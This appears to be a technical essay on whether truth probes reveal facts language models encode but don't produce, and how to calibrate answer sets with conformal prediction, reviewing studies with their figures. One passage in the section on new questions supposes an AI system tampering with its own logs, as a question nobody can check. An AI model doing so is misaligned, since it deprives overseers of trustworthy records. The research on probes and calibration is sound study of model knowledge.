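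Finally, the correct answer may be the candidate most closely related to the question. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) raises this problem in an experiment with candidates from a model's own TriviaQA samples. On questions with both correct and wrong candidates, a linear readout of the hidden states picked a correct answer 71% of the time, compared with 54% for choosing from the text alone and 42% for chance. The hidden states therefore added information that the wording didn't reveal, and the correct answers here had not been added from a database. But the result covers only correct answers that the model can produce, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of those it never samples.

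### Adding wrong answers from outside

The missing control is a set of wrong answers from the same source as the reference answers. On each question where all the samples were wrong, a researcher could replace the reference answer with the reference answer to a different question of the same type, then count how often this decoy ranks above every sampled answer. If decoys also came first on one question in eight, the original result would not be evidence that the model knows the fact. If they came first on one question in a hundred, most of the original result would still be evidence of knowledge.

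The decoys would have to be plausible. A kitchen appliance manufacturer is easy to reject as the maker of a bus, so a better decoy would be another bus maker, such as Scania, under a name to which the model assigns about the same probability as "Volvo Buses". For a question about a marriage, the decoy should be someone from the right country and period. Adding the reference together with nine such decoys would also help, because a probe that responded only to the source of a name would rank the reference above all nine about 10% of the time.

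No published study appears to have run this control with a truth probe on factual questions. Villuri and colleagues used a similar design for a task in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a statement of its final position. Every wrong position is the correct endpoint of another path of similar length, so the right and wrong candidates come from the same source. A probe given only the candidate had an AUROC of 0.500, which is chance. When a model with 0.6 billion parameters was also given the path, the probe reached 0.704 for paths of two or three moves, but only 0.581 for four to six. The design can therefore detect a signal when there is one and give a result near chance when there isn't. However, the ant task requires calculation rather than recall, which is what the Volvo question requires.

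The closest test on factual questions uses the model's output instead of its hidden states. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave models the first token of the correct answer to questions they had answered wrongly, then let them continue. They tested 16 models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. For answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors in English, depending on the model. A random first token lowered accuracy, and so did a plausible but wrong one in the models where they tested it.

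A correct first token also gives away information. Someone who had never heard of the B58 might still complete "Vol" as "Volvo". Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct starts with incorrect ones that led to the same type of answer and that the model found equally probable. Even when the correct start was not among the model's top candidates, the model continued it more confidently than the incorrect one. The incorrect starts serve roughly the same purpose for first tokens as decoys would for whole answers, and the result supports the view that models recognise some answers they don't produce. However, the experiment measures the model's own output confidence, so it doesn't show whether Gekhman and colleagues' probe would pass the same test, or how much of the 7.2% would remain.

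Models rarely found the correct start without the reference answer. When Sok and colleagues searched over possible first characters without it, accuracy improved little because the models still preferred their own wrong starts.

### Facts that are encoded but not recalled

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* measures a similar gap without probes, so it can include models whose hidden states are not public. It tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each fact and eight answers to each question.

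Two of the ten questions test whether the model encodes the fact. The model receives the beginning of a Wikipedia page, typically about 100 words, ending just before the fact. It then either completes the sentence or answers a question about the fact. A fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers to either task are correct.

Four more questions test recall without the surrounding text. Two ask for the entity that comes later on the page, such as the club where Oasis played their first gig, and two reverse the question and ask for the band. The model counts as knowing the fact only if it gives mostly correct answers to all four. The remaining questions are multiple-choice versions.

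The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts, and with reasoning they failed on 11% to 12%. In the Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters reduced encoding failures from 85% of facts to 23%. But the larger models couldn't reliably retrieve many of the facts they encoded, so recall failures became more common, reaching up to 40% without reasoning.

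Rare facts show the same difference. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the rarely visited ones. For strong models and facts of this kind, recall is therefore a much bigger obstacle than storage.

The multiple-choice questions also provide some evidence of recognition. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it encoded when the question followed the order of the page and 74% when the question was reversed. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were easier for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. The three wrong options matched the correct one in type and theme, so the models could not identify it by those features alone. But a language model wrote the wrong options, and the correct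 one may have stood out for some other reason.

The definitions widen the gap between encoding and recall, because one successful task counts as encoding a fact, but one failure out of four counts as not knowing it. The beginning of the page may also help a model guess a fact it doesn't encode. The researchers tried to exclude guessable facts but could not check what each model had stored.

Sampling may also find an answer that the model fails to recall under this test. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, it fails the majority test, but eight samples would include a correct answer about 98% of the time. The figures therefore don't show how often a large pool of samples would lack the right answer. Nor do they show that a probe is needed to find it, since the model produces every fact counted as encoded when it gets the right prompt. They do suggest that better prompts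 could bring many missing answers into the pool.

### Reasoning before answering

One such way is to let the model write out its reasoning before it answers. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues tested this in *Thinking to Recall* (2026) with Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all run with reasoning on or off. They drew up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 factual questions and measured the share of questions with at least one correct answer. This share is the coverage ceiling for a set made from those samples.

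Reasoning raised the ceiling for every model on both datasets, and the gain often grew with the number of samples. In some cases the ceiling nearly doubled, as for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected selection of difficult factual questions. Most questions need only one fact, and the researchers found no evidence that complex questions benefited more, so breaking a problem into steps can't explain most of the gain.

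They tested two other explanations with Gemini-2.5-Flash. One is that writing more tokens gives the model more computation before it answers, regardless of their content. To isolate this effect, they replaced the reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single answer rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, which includes the question types from the Volvo experiment.

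The model might simply perform better in reasoning mode, so a control used the filler sentence only once. Longer filler did consistently better, which suggests that the extra computation helped. On SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined, and no amount of filler matched real reasoning across the full range of sample sizes.

The other explanation is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. Gekhman and colleagues used a language model to extract the facts from each reasoning text. They removed facts already in the question and any statement linking the question to the reference answer or to the tested model's final answer. They gave the remaining facts to the tested model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain from reasoning and worked much better than meaningless text of the same length.

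In one example, researchers asked a model to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it gave a wrong name. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. After the researchers removed the statement about the tenth king, the facts about the other kings were still enough for the model to answer correctly, but filler text was not.

A fact that passes the filter could still leak the correct answer by mentioning it without linking it to the question. In a stricter version, Gekhman and colleagues removed every fact that named the answer. The remaining facts helped less, but still considerably more than filler.

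Greater variety in the answers could also raise the ceiling by producing more lucky guesses. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports some evidence against this. In models trained to reason, reasoning made correct answers to the same question more consistent. It recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that these models encoded but couldn't directly recall, and at most 20% of those they didn't encode. Lucky guesses would not favour encoded facts in this way, although a model could sometimes infer an answer from related facts it stored.

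Reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used web searches to check the facts in each reasoning text. On SimpleQA-Verified, texts with no errors led to correct answers 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for texts with at least one false statement. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of the difference arises because harder questions produce both more false statements and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared texts for the same question.

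Using only reasoning texts whose facts were all correct would raise accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. This isn't very practical, because anyone who can look up all the intermediate facts could probably look up the answer too.

For a candidate set, the main advantage of reasoning is that it leaves the model's weights unchanged. A researcher can collect answers with reasoning on, discard the reasoning texts and pass each answer to the probe with the original question. The probe then scores every candidate in the same format, without the reasoning text influencing the score. With the text in its input, a high score might reflect only the text's conclusion.

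### Reinforcement learning

Training can also make rare correct answers more common. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on models that answered without writing any reasoning. For each training question, the model sampled a group of answers and a larger model marked them. Training then made the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. To prevent the model from memorising test answers, the researchers removed test questions about facts that also appeared in the training data.

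On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 22.8% to 36.9% for OLMo-2-7B and from 21.4% to 34.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. The average relative gain across three datasets was about 27%. On SimpleQA, however, the models started with at most 5.4% accuracy and none made a meaningful gain, probably because they sampled too few correct answers to learn from.

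Yang and colleagues drew 128 answers from each original model to see which of its errors the training corrected. On Natural Questions, the trained model answered correctly about 52% of the time when 9 to 16 of the original model's 128 answers were correct, and still did so 6% to 13% of the time when none were. They conclude that the training brought out facts the models already encoded but almost never stated.

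That interpretation is reasonable, especially since the test facts were not in the training data. But an answer with a probability of 1% has a 28% chance of being absent from 128 draws, so some of these answers were uncommon rather than deeply hidden. A trained model that guesses better will also sometimes be right about facts it doesn't encode. Comparing the gains on obscure facts with those on easily guessed facts would help separate knowledge from better guessing.

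With one or two samples, the models trained with reinforcement learning found a correct answer about as often as the original models did with 16 or 32. With 256 samples each, the gap was much smaller. Reinforcement learning would therefore help most when the pool of candidates is small, and would do less to increase the chance that a large pool contains a correct answer.

Training also changes the model under study. The trained model's hidden states differ from the original's, so a researcher would have to check whether the old probe still works, and probably fit a new one. The threshold would also need recalibrating. Even then, a high score would show what the trained model encodes, which is only indirect evidence about the original. One compromise would be to take candidates from the trained model but score them with a probe on the original. The scores would then be based on the original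 model's hidden states, although the candidates would come from an outside source.

### Lists and retrieval

The most direct way to add missing answers is to take them from an outside source, such as a list of every company in a database or the names on pages that a search engine returns. The coverage ceiling then depends on whether that source includes the right answer, not on whether the model can produce it. For capitals, a complete list would bring the ceiling close to 100%.

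But more candidates also mean more rivals for the correct answer. If a question has one correct candidate and m wrong ones, and no scores tie, the number of wrong candidates ranked above the correct one is

(1 − K) × m

where K is the share of wrong candidates that score below the correct one. With a K of 0.99, two of 200 wrong candidates rank above the correct answer, but so do 100 of 10,000. Many names on a long list are easy to reject, so adding them would usually raise K and soften the effect. The hard ones remain, however. A full list of companies would include every other bus maker, and the model might have suggested only a few of them.

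These extra rivals make the sets longer. If a threshold lets through 1% of the wrong names, a list of 200 adds about two of them to the set, and a list of 10,000 adds about 100. The extra rivals don't reduce coverage if the threshold stays the same, because the probe scores each candidate separately, so adding a new name can't remove an old one.

Retrieval gives a shorter list of candidates, but the list contains more information about the right answer. A search for "Volvo B58" would mostly return pages about Volvo's buses, and the right answer might be the company named most often on them. A probe that favoured names closely related to the question could choose it even if the model had never encoded who made the bus. That may not matter to someone who just wants the answer, but a researcher who counted it as latent knowledge would be crediting the model with what the search engine found.

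Even an ordinary list of options can reveal that a model recognises a correct answer it does not produce. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, a probe trained to identify the correct option was consistently more accurate than the models' own choices. The probe can evidently use candidates supplied by someone else, but the test writers had already ensured that one of them was correct.

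Researchers could measure how much the list contributes by running the same procedure on facts the model can't have encoded, such as events after its training data ends. If the probe still ranked the right names first, the information would have to come from the list, from the wording of the question or from general knowledge about what makes an answer plausible. Researchers could also draw decoys from the same search results, so the correct answer would no longer be the only relevant name.

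Recording where each candidate came from also helps. Suppose a set contains "Volvo Buses" from a database and "BMW" from the model's samples. If the probe ranks "Volvo Buses" first, the user has a good reason to check that answer. To claim that the model already knew it, a researcher would also have to show that "Scania", taken from the same database, would not have scored equally well.

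## Calibrating a set with probe scores

A user needs a rule for deciding which candidate answers to report, wherever they come from. Combining a truth probe with split conformal prediction provides such a rule, but requires four separate groups of questions with known answers.

### The combined procedure

1. Train: fit a probe for each layer on the first group of questions.
2. Choose: use the second group to pick a layer and settle anything else that affects the scores, such as which wording represents a semantic cluster.
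3. Calibrate: sample and group answers to each question in the third group, then score every candidate with the chosen probe. A question's nonconformity score is 1 minus the highest probe score among its admissible candidates, or infinity if it has none. The usual split conformal rule then gives the threshold.
4. Test: build prediction sets for the fourth group and measure their coverage and size.

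The third step uses the highest score because a set needs only one admissible answer for coverage. A set contains an admissible answer exactly when it contains the highest-scoring admissible answer.

As with any split conformal method, the groups have to stay separate.

Suppose calibration gives a threshold of 0.60 and a new question has four candidate answers. A candidate stays in the set if 1 minus its probe score is at most 0.60, so it needs a probe score of at least 0.40.

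| Candidate | Probe score | 1 − probe score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.18 | yes |
| B | 0.55 | 0.45 | yes |
| C | 0.31 | 0.69 | no |
| D | 0.05 | 0.95 | no |

The user sees A and B regardless of which answer is correct. If B is correct, the question is covered even though the probe ranked B second. If C is correct, this is a selection failure, and if none of the four is correct, it is a sampling failure.

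The score of 0.82 doesn't mean that A has an 82% chance of being correct. The coverage guarantee is still an average over many questions, so it doesn't give a probability for this particular pair.

### What coverage shows about a probe

Like other split conformal guarantees, this one would hold even if the probe were useless. In the earlier example, 99 of the 499 calibration questions have no admissible sample, and the target risk is 25%. Suppose a researcher replaces the probe's scores with random numbers between 0 and 1, and each of the other 400 questions has one admissible candidate. The threshold rises to about 0.94, so each candidate has about a 94% chance of staying in the set, and a question with ten candidates keeps about 9.4 of them on average. These sets still contain an admissible answer for 75% of questions.

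Reaching the target therefore shows that the model's samples often include a correct answer and that the threshold doesn't remove too many correct answers. It doesn't show that the model has latent knowledge, because that would require evidence that the activations help separate right answers from wrong ones.

A conformal guarantee also depends on what the researcher counts as a success, which need not be truth. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes to predict what a model would write. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B wrote an explanation before answering each multiple-choice question. The probe used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict which option the model would choose. Ashok and May set a confidence threshold so that at least 90% of the predictions above it matched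 the model's choice on held-out questions.

Accepting the confident predictions and skipping the explanations cut computation by 65% on average across 27 classification datasets, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points. But when Ashok and May trained probes to predict whether the model's answer would be wrong, the probes performed close to chance. So the same kind of probe, calibrated in the same way, can predict very reliably what a model will say but not whether it is true.

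Their threshold rule is also weaker than standard conformal prediction. They choose the threshold using the measured accuracy of the accepted predictions and don't allow for sampling error, so the usual proof doesn't apply. When the probes predicted whether a model would follow a required output format, accuracy on the confident predictions fell as low as 84%.

### Set size as evidence

As with multiple-choice questions, the size of the sets is more informative. If a probe's scores contain information that the output probabilities lack, the probe should exclude more wrong answers while keeping the same share of correct ones. Sets smaller than those the best external score gives, at equal coverage and from the same candidates, would therefore be evidence of latent knowledge. No published study appears to have made this comparison with a trained truth probe and sampled answers to open questions.

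Set sizes should be compared at equal coverage, because any method can shrink its sets by leaving out correct answers. To guard against this, *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to text classifiers, also measures compactness among only the sets that contain the correct label. The comparison also has to use the same candidates, because a pool with fewer wrong answers produces smaller sets under any score.

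The closest experiment with a trained score, *Prune 'n Predict* (Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues, 2025), used multiple-choice questions. The researchers trained a small neural network to score each option from the hidden state of the model's next-to-last layer and the logits, the output scores that the model converts into probabilities. The training rewarded small sets and penalised coverage that strayed from 95%. They then calibrated a new threshold on separate questions and compared the resulting sets with sets based on the model's option probabilities.

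They tested three models on three datasets with 4, 10 or 15 options per question, for 27 combinations. In 17 of them, the trained score gave significantly smaller sets at similar coverage. With Gemma-2 and ten options on TruthfulQA, the average set shrank from 7.52 options to 5.64 while coverage rose from 95.4% to 97.2%. In another six combinations, the sets were smaller but coverage was significantly lower. For example, Llama-3's sets for four-option TruthfulQA questions shrank from 3.34 options to 2.69, partly because they lost correct answers, and coverage fell from about 96% to 92.4%. The remaining four combinations showed no significant difference in set size.

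Even the 17 clear results don't show that the hidden state helped. The network learned from labelled examples and was trained specifically to produce small sets, while the option probabilities had neither advantage. Training the same network on the logits alone would separate the effect of the hidden state from the effect of this training. The next-to-last layer is also so close to the output that it may contain little information that the logits lack.

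Vishwakarma and colleagues wanted small sets so that they could ask the model each question again with only the options in the prediction set. Accuracy rose in 24 of the 27 combinations, significantly in 13. Fewer wrong options make a question easier, so this improvement isn't evidence of hidden knowledge either.

For open questions, the comparison should also include a score computed only from the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* compared pairs of answers to the same question, one correct and one incorrect, using 48 tokens from before the model stated its conclusion. A simple word-frequency classifier ordered 76% of the 237 pairs correctly, compared with 71% for a probe on the hidden states. If such a classifier gave sets as small as the probe's, the probe's small sets would not be evidence that it uses information beyond the wording.

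### Layer-wise Information scores

*Beyond Surface Statistics* is closer to the comparison in one respect, because it builds sets from sampled answers to open-ended questions. It computes its internal score with a formula, Layer-wise Information (LI), instead of a trained probe, so it needs labelled answers only for calibration.

The last step of a language model turns the final layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The method applies this step to every layer, so that each layer ℓ has its own probabilities, p_ℓ. For a question x and a sampled answer y with T tokens, it computes how improbable the answer is at that layer:

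H_ℓ(y | x) = −(1/T) Σ log p_ℓ(token | earlier tokens, x)

It repeats the calculation without the question to get H_ℓ(y | ∅), subtracts, and adds up the differences:

LI = Σ [H_ℓ(y | ∅) − H_ℓ(y | x)]

The result is high if the question makes the answer much more probable. Suppose the answer is one token, and at one layer the question raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.20. With natural logarithms, that layer contributes log 20, or about 3.0. If the question lowers the probability from 0.04 to 0.02 at another layer, that layer contributes −0.7, and the total for the two layers is 2.3.

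A company gets no advantage from this score just for being mentioned frequently. But a candidate that repeats part of the question might, since a question about the "Volvo B58" makes the word "Volvo" more probable whether or not Volvo is the right answer. The sum also includes the final layer, whose probabilities are the model's ordinary output, so the score isn't based only on internal layers.

The method next rescales LI within each question so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. For each answer, it averages the rescaled values over the samples that give that answer, then averages the result with the answer's frequency. Suppose ten samples contain "BMW" six times, "Volvo" three times and "Stellantis" once, with LI values of 2.0, 3.0 and 1.0 respectively. The rescaled values are 0.5, 1 and 0, and the combined scores are 0.55, 0.65 and 0.05, so "Volvo" ranks first,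 whereas frequency alone would have put "BMW" first.

The experiments used the same candidates and the same conformal rule for every score, so differences in set size should come from the scores. The table shows results at a target risk of 30%, with calibration and test questions from the same dataset. Each cell gives the failure rate and the average set size. SConU-Pro is an earlier method that relies on sampled outputs. The entropy score is semantic entropy for TriviaQA and CoQA, which have open questions, and predictive entropy for MedMCQA, a multiple-choice medical exam.

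| Dataset and model | Entropy | SConU-Pro | LI with frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen-2.5-7B | 22.9%, 2.46 | 21.5%, 2.30 | 19.2%, 1.98 |
| TriviaQA, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 22.4%, 2.39 | 20.9%, 2.24 | 18.7%, 1.92 |
| CoQA, Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.8%, 2.58 | 22.3%, 2.42 | 22.6%, 2.09 |
| CoQA, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 23.4%, 2.50 | 22.0%, 2.36 | 22.1%, 2.03 |
| MedMCQA, Qwen-2.5-7B | 24.6%, 1.84 | 23.2%, 1.70 | 22.6%, 1.63 |
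| MedMCQA, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 24.0%, 1.76 | 22.7%, 1.64 | 22.1%, 1.58 |

On the open questions, the sets were about 14% smaller than SConU-Pro's. Lower coverage can't explain this, since the failure rate was almost the same on CoQA and lower on TriviaQA. On MedMCQA, the sets were only about 4% smaller. The paper reports its clearest gains when calibration and test questions come from different subjects.

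These results suggest that something in the combined score helps, but they don't show that the inner layers are responsible. Half of the score is answer frequency, which is external, and the experiments don't test either half alone. The useful control would be LI computed from only the final layer, which is an external score built the same way. The baselines also leave out P(True), the strongest external score in the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues.

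When all the samples are identical, their LI values are equal, so rescaling gives each of them 0 instead of 1. A unanimous answer therefore gets a combined score of 0.50, less than the 0.65 that "Volvo" got with three samples out of ten. Many questions could tie at 0.50, which might help explain why the failure rates are so far below the 30% target. Without ties, roughly 2,000 calibration questions should bring the rates close to 30%.

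### Ranking within a question and thresholding across questions

A conformal set depends on scores that rank a correct candidate above the wrong ones for the same question and are also comparable across questions. Rescaling matters because a score may not do both. The same cut-off applies to every question, so a score of 0.4 has to mean roughly the same thing for a question about buses as for one about novels.

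In an earlier example, a probe ranked the candidates for every question perfectly, but its scores were lower on half the questions. A threshold low enough to include the correct answers for that half also included every wrong answer for the other half. Rescaling fixes this because every correct answer then scores 1 and every wrong answer scores 0.

A probe can also be well calibrated overall but weak at separating correct from incorrect answers to the same question. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the hidden state between a model's reasoning and its answer. On TriviaQA, the average gap between the probe's score and the actual rate of correct answers was 1.5 percentage points for Qwen3-14B, compared with 17.8 points for the confidence the model stated in words. But the probe mainly detected which questions the model could answer.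 Among samples for the same question, its AUROC was only 0.650, and 0.637 for a second model, Ministral-3-8B, which is no better than answer frequency. Choosing the sample with the highest probe score was about as accurate as a majority vote.

A probe that reads the answer's tokens may rank candidates better than this one, which reads the hidden state before the model writes its answer. But confidence scores often rank answers to the same question less accurately than answers to different questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested several scores and found this in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and score. One score, the logit gap, put 80.1% of pairs in the right order when the two answers came from different questions, but only 58.3% when they came from the same question. Its pooled AUROC was 0.799, close to the figure for different questions, because about 99% of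 the pairs were of that kind.

When a dataset has only one answer per question, every pair of answers that AUROC compares comes from two different questions. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that a score measuring only difficulty could then produce any AUROC, however high. Choosing a probe's layer by pooled AUROC therefore selects almost entirely for the ability to separate easy questions from hard ones. For prediction sets, it would make more sense to set a provisional threshold for each layer on the second group of questions and pick the layer that gives the smallest sets.

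Set size can also mislead, because a score that measures only a question's difficulty can produce small sets without distinguishing between answers to the same question. Suppose that 80 of 100 questions are easy, with three candidates each, one of them correct. The other 20 are hard, with 20 candidates each, and only ten of them have a correct candidate. If the score is high for every candidate on the easy questions and low for every candidate on the hard ones, a threshold between the two would keep all three candidates for each easy question and return an empty set for each hard one. Coverage would be 80% and the average set size 2.4. With random scores, reaching the same coverage would require keeping about 89% of all candidates, for an average set size of 5.7.

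A researcher could check for this by shuffling the probe's scores among the candidates for each question and recalibrating. Shuffling preserves the general level of the scores for each question but destroys the ranking of the candidates. If the sets stayed just as small, the probe would have contributed only an estimate of each question's difficulty. Reporting the share of empty sets would also help.

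### When every candidate is wrong

Rescaling removes differences in overall score level between questions, but low scores may be the only sign that all the candidates are wrong. Suppose the model had never sampled "Volvo" and the pool for the bus question contained only the four wrong answers. The probe scored these between 0.002 and 0.065, with "BMW Group" highest. After rescaling, "BMW Group" would score 1 and have a nonconformity score of 0, so it would enter the set at any threshold.

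The coverage guarantee still holds because the rescaling uses no reference answers and treats every question alike. But each rescaled score depends on the rest of the pool, unlike the probe's own scores. Adding "Volvo Buses", with a probe score of 0.465, would lower the rescaled score of "BMW Group" from 1 to about 0.14.

Unscaled scores at least allow an empty set. With the threshold of 0.60, a question whose best candidate has a probe score of 0.30 gets no answers, which a user could read as an abstention. An empty set counts as a failure under the coverage guarantee, so at a target risk of 25%, on average at most 25% of questions can have one. Ideally these would be the questions on which sampling failed, but the guarantee doesn't ensure this.

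Low scores for every candidate aren't enough to reject the whole pool. If the scores are well calibrated, a candidate with a score of 0.10 is correct about 10% of the time. If five candidates each score 0.10 and at most one can be correct, the chance that one of them is correct is 50%, though few probes are calibrated well enough for this sum to be reliable. In the Volvo example, the highest score among the sampled candidates was only 0.080, for the acceptable answer "Volvo". A rule that rejected the pool whenever all the scores were below 0.10 would have rejected that answer.

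It may be better to decide separately whether to answer a question and which responses to include. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) calibrates a separate rule for each decision. With a truth probe, the highest unscaled score could help decide whether to abstain, and the rescaled scores could select the answers.

### True, false and neither

A low probe score can also mean either that the model encodes information that contradicts the candidate or that it encodes nothing relevant. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that a probe trained only on true and false statements can't distinguish these cases.

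The dataset contains about 22,700 statements on where cities are, what drugs treat and what words mean. Some concern invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A model can't have learned whether such a statement is true, so the statement is labeled "neither". To keep the test fair, a statement and its negation are always kept in the same split.

They first trained several standard probes on true and false statements and used conformal prediction to find the range of scores typical of each. The probes often confidently labelled statements about invented things true or false, though their scores should have fallen outside both ranges. For one layer of Llama-3-8B, this happened to most of the statements about invented cities. The conformal guarantee didn't cover these statements because it requires calibration and test data to be exchangeable, and the calibration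 set contained no invented names.

Checking for low scores may fail to detect that no candidate is true, because a two-way probe may still give a high score to a statement the model has no information about.

The alternative that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose is called sAwMIL, for sparse-aware multiple-instance learning. It doesn't assume that the last token carries the signal. To train the detector for true statements, they follow three steps:

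1. Fit a linear classifier that looks for at least one high-scoring token in each true statement and none in the others.
2. Mark the highest-scoring tokens as positive examples, but only if they come from the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia."
3. Fit a final linear classifier on individual tokens, using these marks as labels.

They train detectors for "false" and "neither" in the same way, then convert the three outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. The nonconformity score of a label with probability p is

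(1 − (p − highest probability among the other labels)) / 2

If the probabilities are 0.70 for "true", 0.20 for "false" and 0.10 for "neither", the scores are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.80. A threshold of 0.60 would leave only "true". The set contains labels for one statement, not answers to a question. The probe abstains unless exactly one label remains.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on each of the three topics. On average, sAwMIL classified statements better than the two-way probes, on both its training topic and the others. It also outperformed a simpler three-way classifier in 46 of the 48 model-topic combinations when both used whole sentences. The simpler classifier did about as well when it used only the last token, so it may be good enough for candidates that are just a name.

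The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites. Their effective rank, which would be close to 1 if both lay on a single axis and can be at most 2, was 1.93 for sAwMIL. The researchers also shifted the models' hidden states along each probe's direction and measured how much more this affected the probability of the correct continuation than the probability of random tokens. The standardised effect was 0.439 for sAwMIL and 0.155 for a simple probe based on the difference between average hidden states. Another two-way probe reached 0.411 but classified statements poorly on new topics, so influence over the output doesn't by itself show that a direction represents truth.

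A third label, "neither", could help with the problem of elimination. One could turn each candidate answer into a statement, such as "The Volvo B58 is produced by Volvo Buses." If the model encodes only that the other companies are wrong, the ideal label for this statement would be "neither", even though "Volvo Buses" ranks first. If every candidate were labeled "false" or "neither", the user would have reason to suspect a sampling failure.

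But it isn't clear that "neither" would work this way with real names. All the training examples for this label contain invented words, so the probe may have learned to detect unfamiliar names. "BMW" and "Scania" are familiar names even to a model that hasn't learned who makes the B58. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need further validation, and suggest testing facts that are newer than a model's training data.

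Errors also accumulate across candidates. They calibrated their sets to include the right label for 90% of statements. If that rate held for each of eight candidates, the chance that all eight sets included the right label could be as low as 20%. Guaranteeing 90% for all eight together would require 98.75% for each, and many sets would then probably contain more than one label.

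## Questions that differ from the calibration questions

Calibration needs questions with known answers, but people most want to use probes on questions whose answers nobody can check. A company might calibrate a truth probe on trivia and then use it to ask whether a new chemical is safe, or whether an AI system has tampered with its own logs. The coverage guarantee applies to those questions only if they are exchangeable with the trivia, and there is no reason to expect that.

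### Where the coverage argument fails

*Beyond Surface Statistics* applies the proof of coverage to sampled answers. The proof requires the new question's score to be equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores, so it fails if the new question comes from a different source.

With 99 calibration questions and a target risk of 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If only 60% of hard questions have a correct answer with a score at or below it, coverage on hard questions is 60%. The calibration data don't show this, and measuring it would require the answers to the hard questions.

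Calibrating on the hard questions that experts can settle doesn't solve this. If they can settle 300 of 1,000, the threshold gives 90% coverage only on questions of that kind. If coverage on the other 700 is 50%, the overall figure is 62%. For 90% coverage on all 1,000, the experts would have to choose 300 questions at random and settle every one, however long it took. They can do that when answers are merely expensive to get, as with a laboratory test, but not when nobody knows how to check them.

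Calibration also can't detect a probe that tracks what people would accept instead of what the model represents as true, because the calibration set either omits or mislabels the questions where people are fooled.

### Reweighting the calibration questions

If the new questions merely come in different proportions, the researcher can correct for it. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, assume that the mix of questions changes but the relation between a question and its answer does not. Each calibration question gets a weight w, the density ratio, which says how much more common such questions are among the new ones. Its score then counts for a share

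w(xᵢ) / (Σ w(xⱼ) + w(x))

where x is the new question and the sum runs over the calibration questions. The remaining share goes to an infinite score that stands for the new question. The threshold is the lowest score at which the shares up to that point add up to at least 1 − α.

Suppose the 99 calibration questions include 90 about novels and 9 about buses, while half of the new questions are about buses. Each bus question then weighs ten times as much as a novel question. For a new question about a bus, the total weight is 190, with 90 from the novel questions, 90 from the bus questions and 10 from the new question itself. Scores up to the threshold must account for 90% of that weight, or 171. Leaving out one of the nine bus questions would reduce the weight covered to at most 170, so the threshold must be high enough to include the worst-scoring correct answer about buses.

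Reweighting also makes the results less stable. These 99 questions are equivalent to only about 33 equally weighted ones, by a standard formula that divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Tibshirani and colleagues saw this with 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. When they changed the mix of test conditions, the coverage of ordinary 90% prediction intervals fell to 82.2%. Reweighting with the true weights raised it to 90.8%, but coverage varied more between runs than it had when the mix was unchanged.

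Researchers can estimate the weights from unlabelled questions, so this step doesn't require answers. *KMM-CP* (2026), which proposes a method for the same problem, notes that the guarantee is exact only when the weights are known. A more serious problem is that every kind of new question must have some chance of appearing in the calibration set, because no weight can make up for a kind that never appears there.

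A researcher could describe questions more coarsely, for example by topic and length, so that checkable and uncheckable questions overlap. But then the probe must treat questions with the same description alike. Among medical questions of equal length, the ones that doctors can answer may also be the ones that textbooks discuss, and the model may have learned far more about them. The threshold would then be too strict even if the weights were correct for topic and length. Detecting this error would again require answers to the uncheckable questions.

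### Limiting the loss of coverage

Another approach is to accept that the questions differ and calculate how much coverage this could cost. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, measure the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. They prove that

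coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢdᵢ

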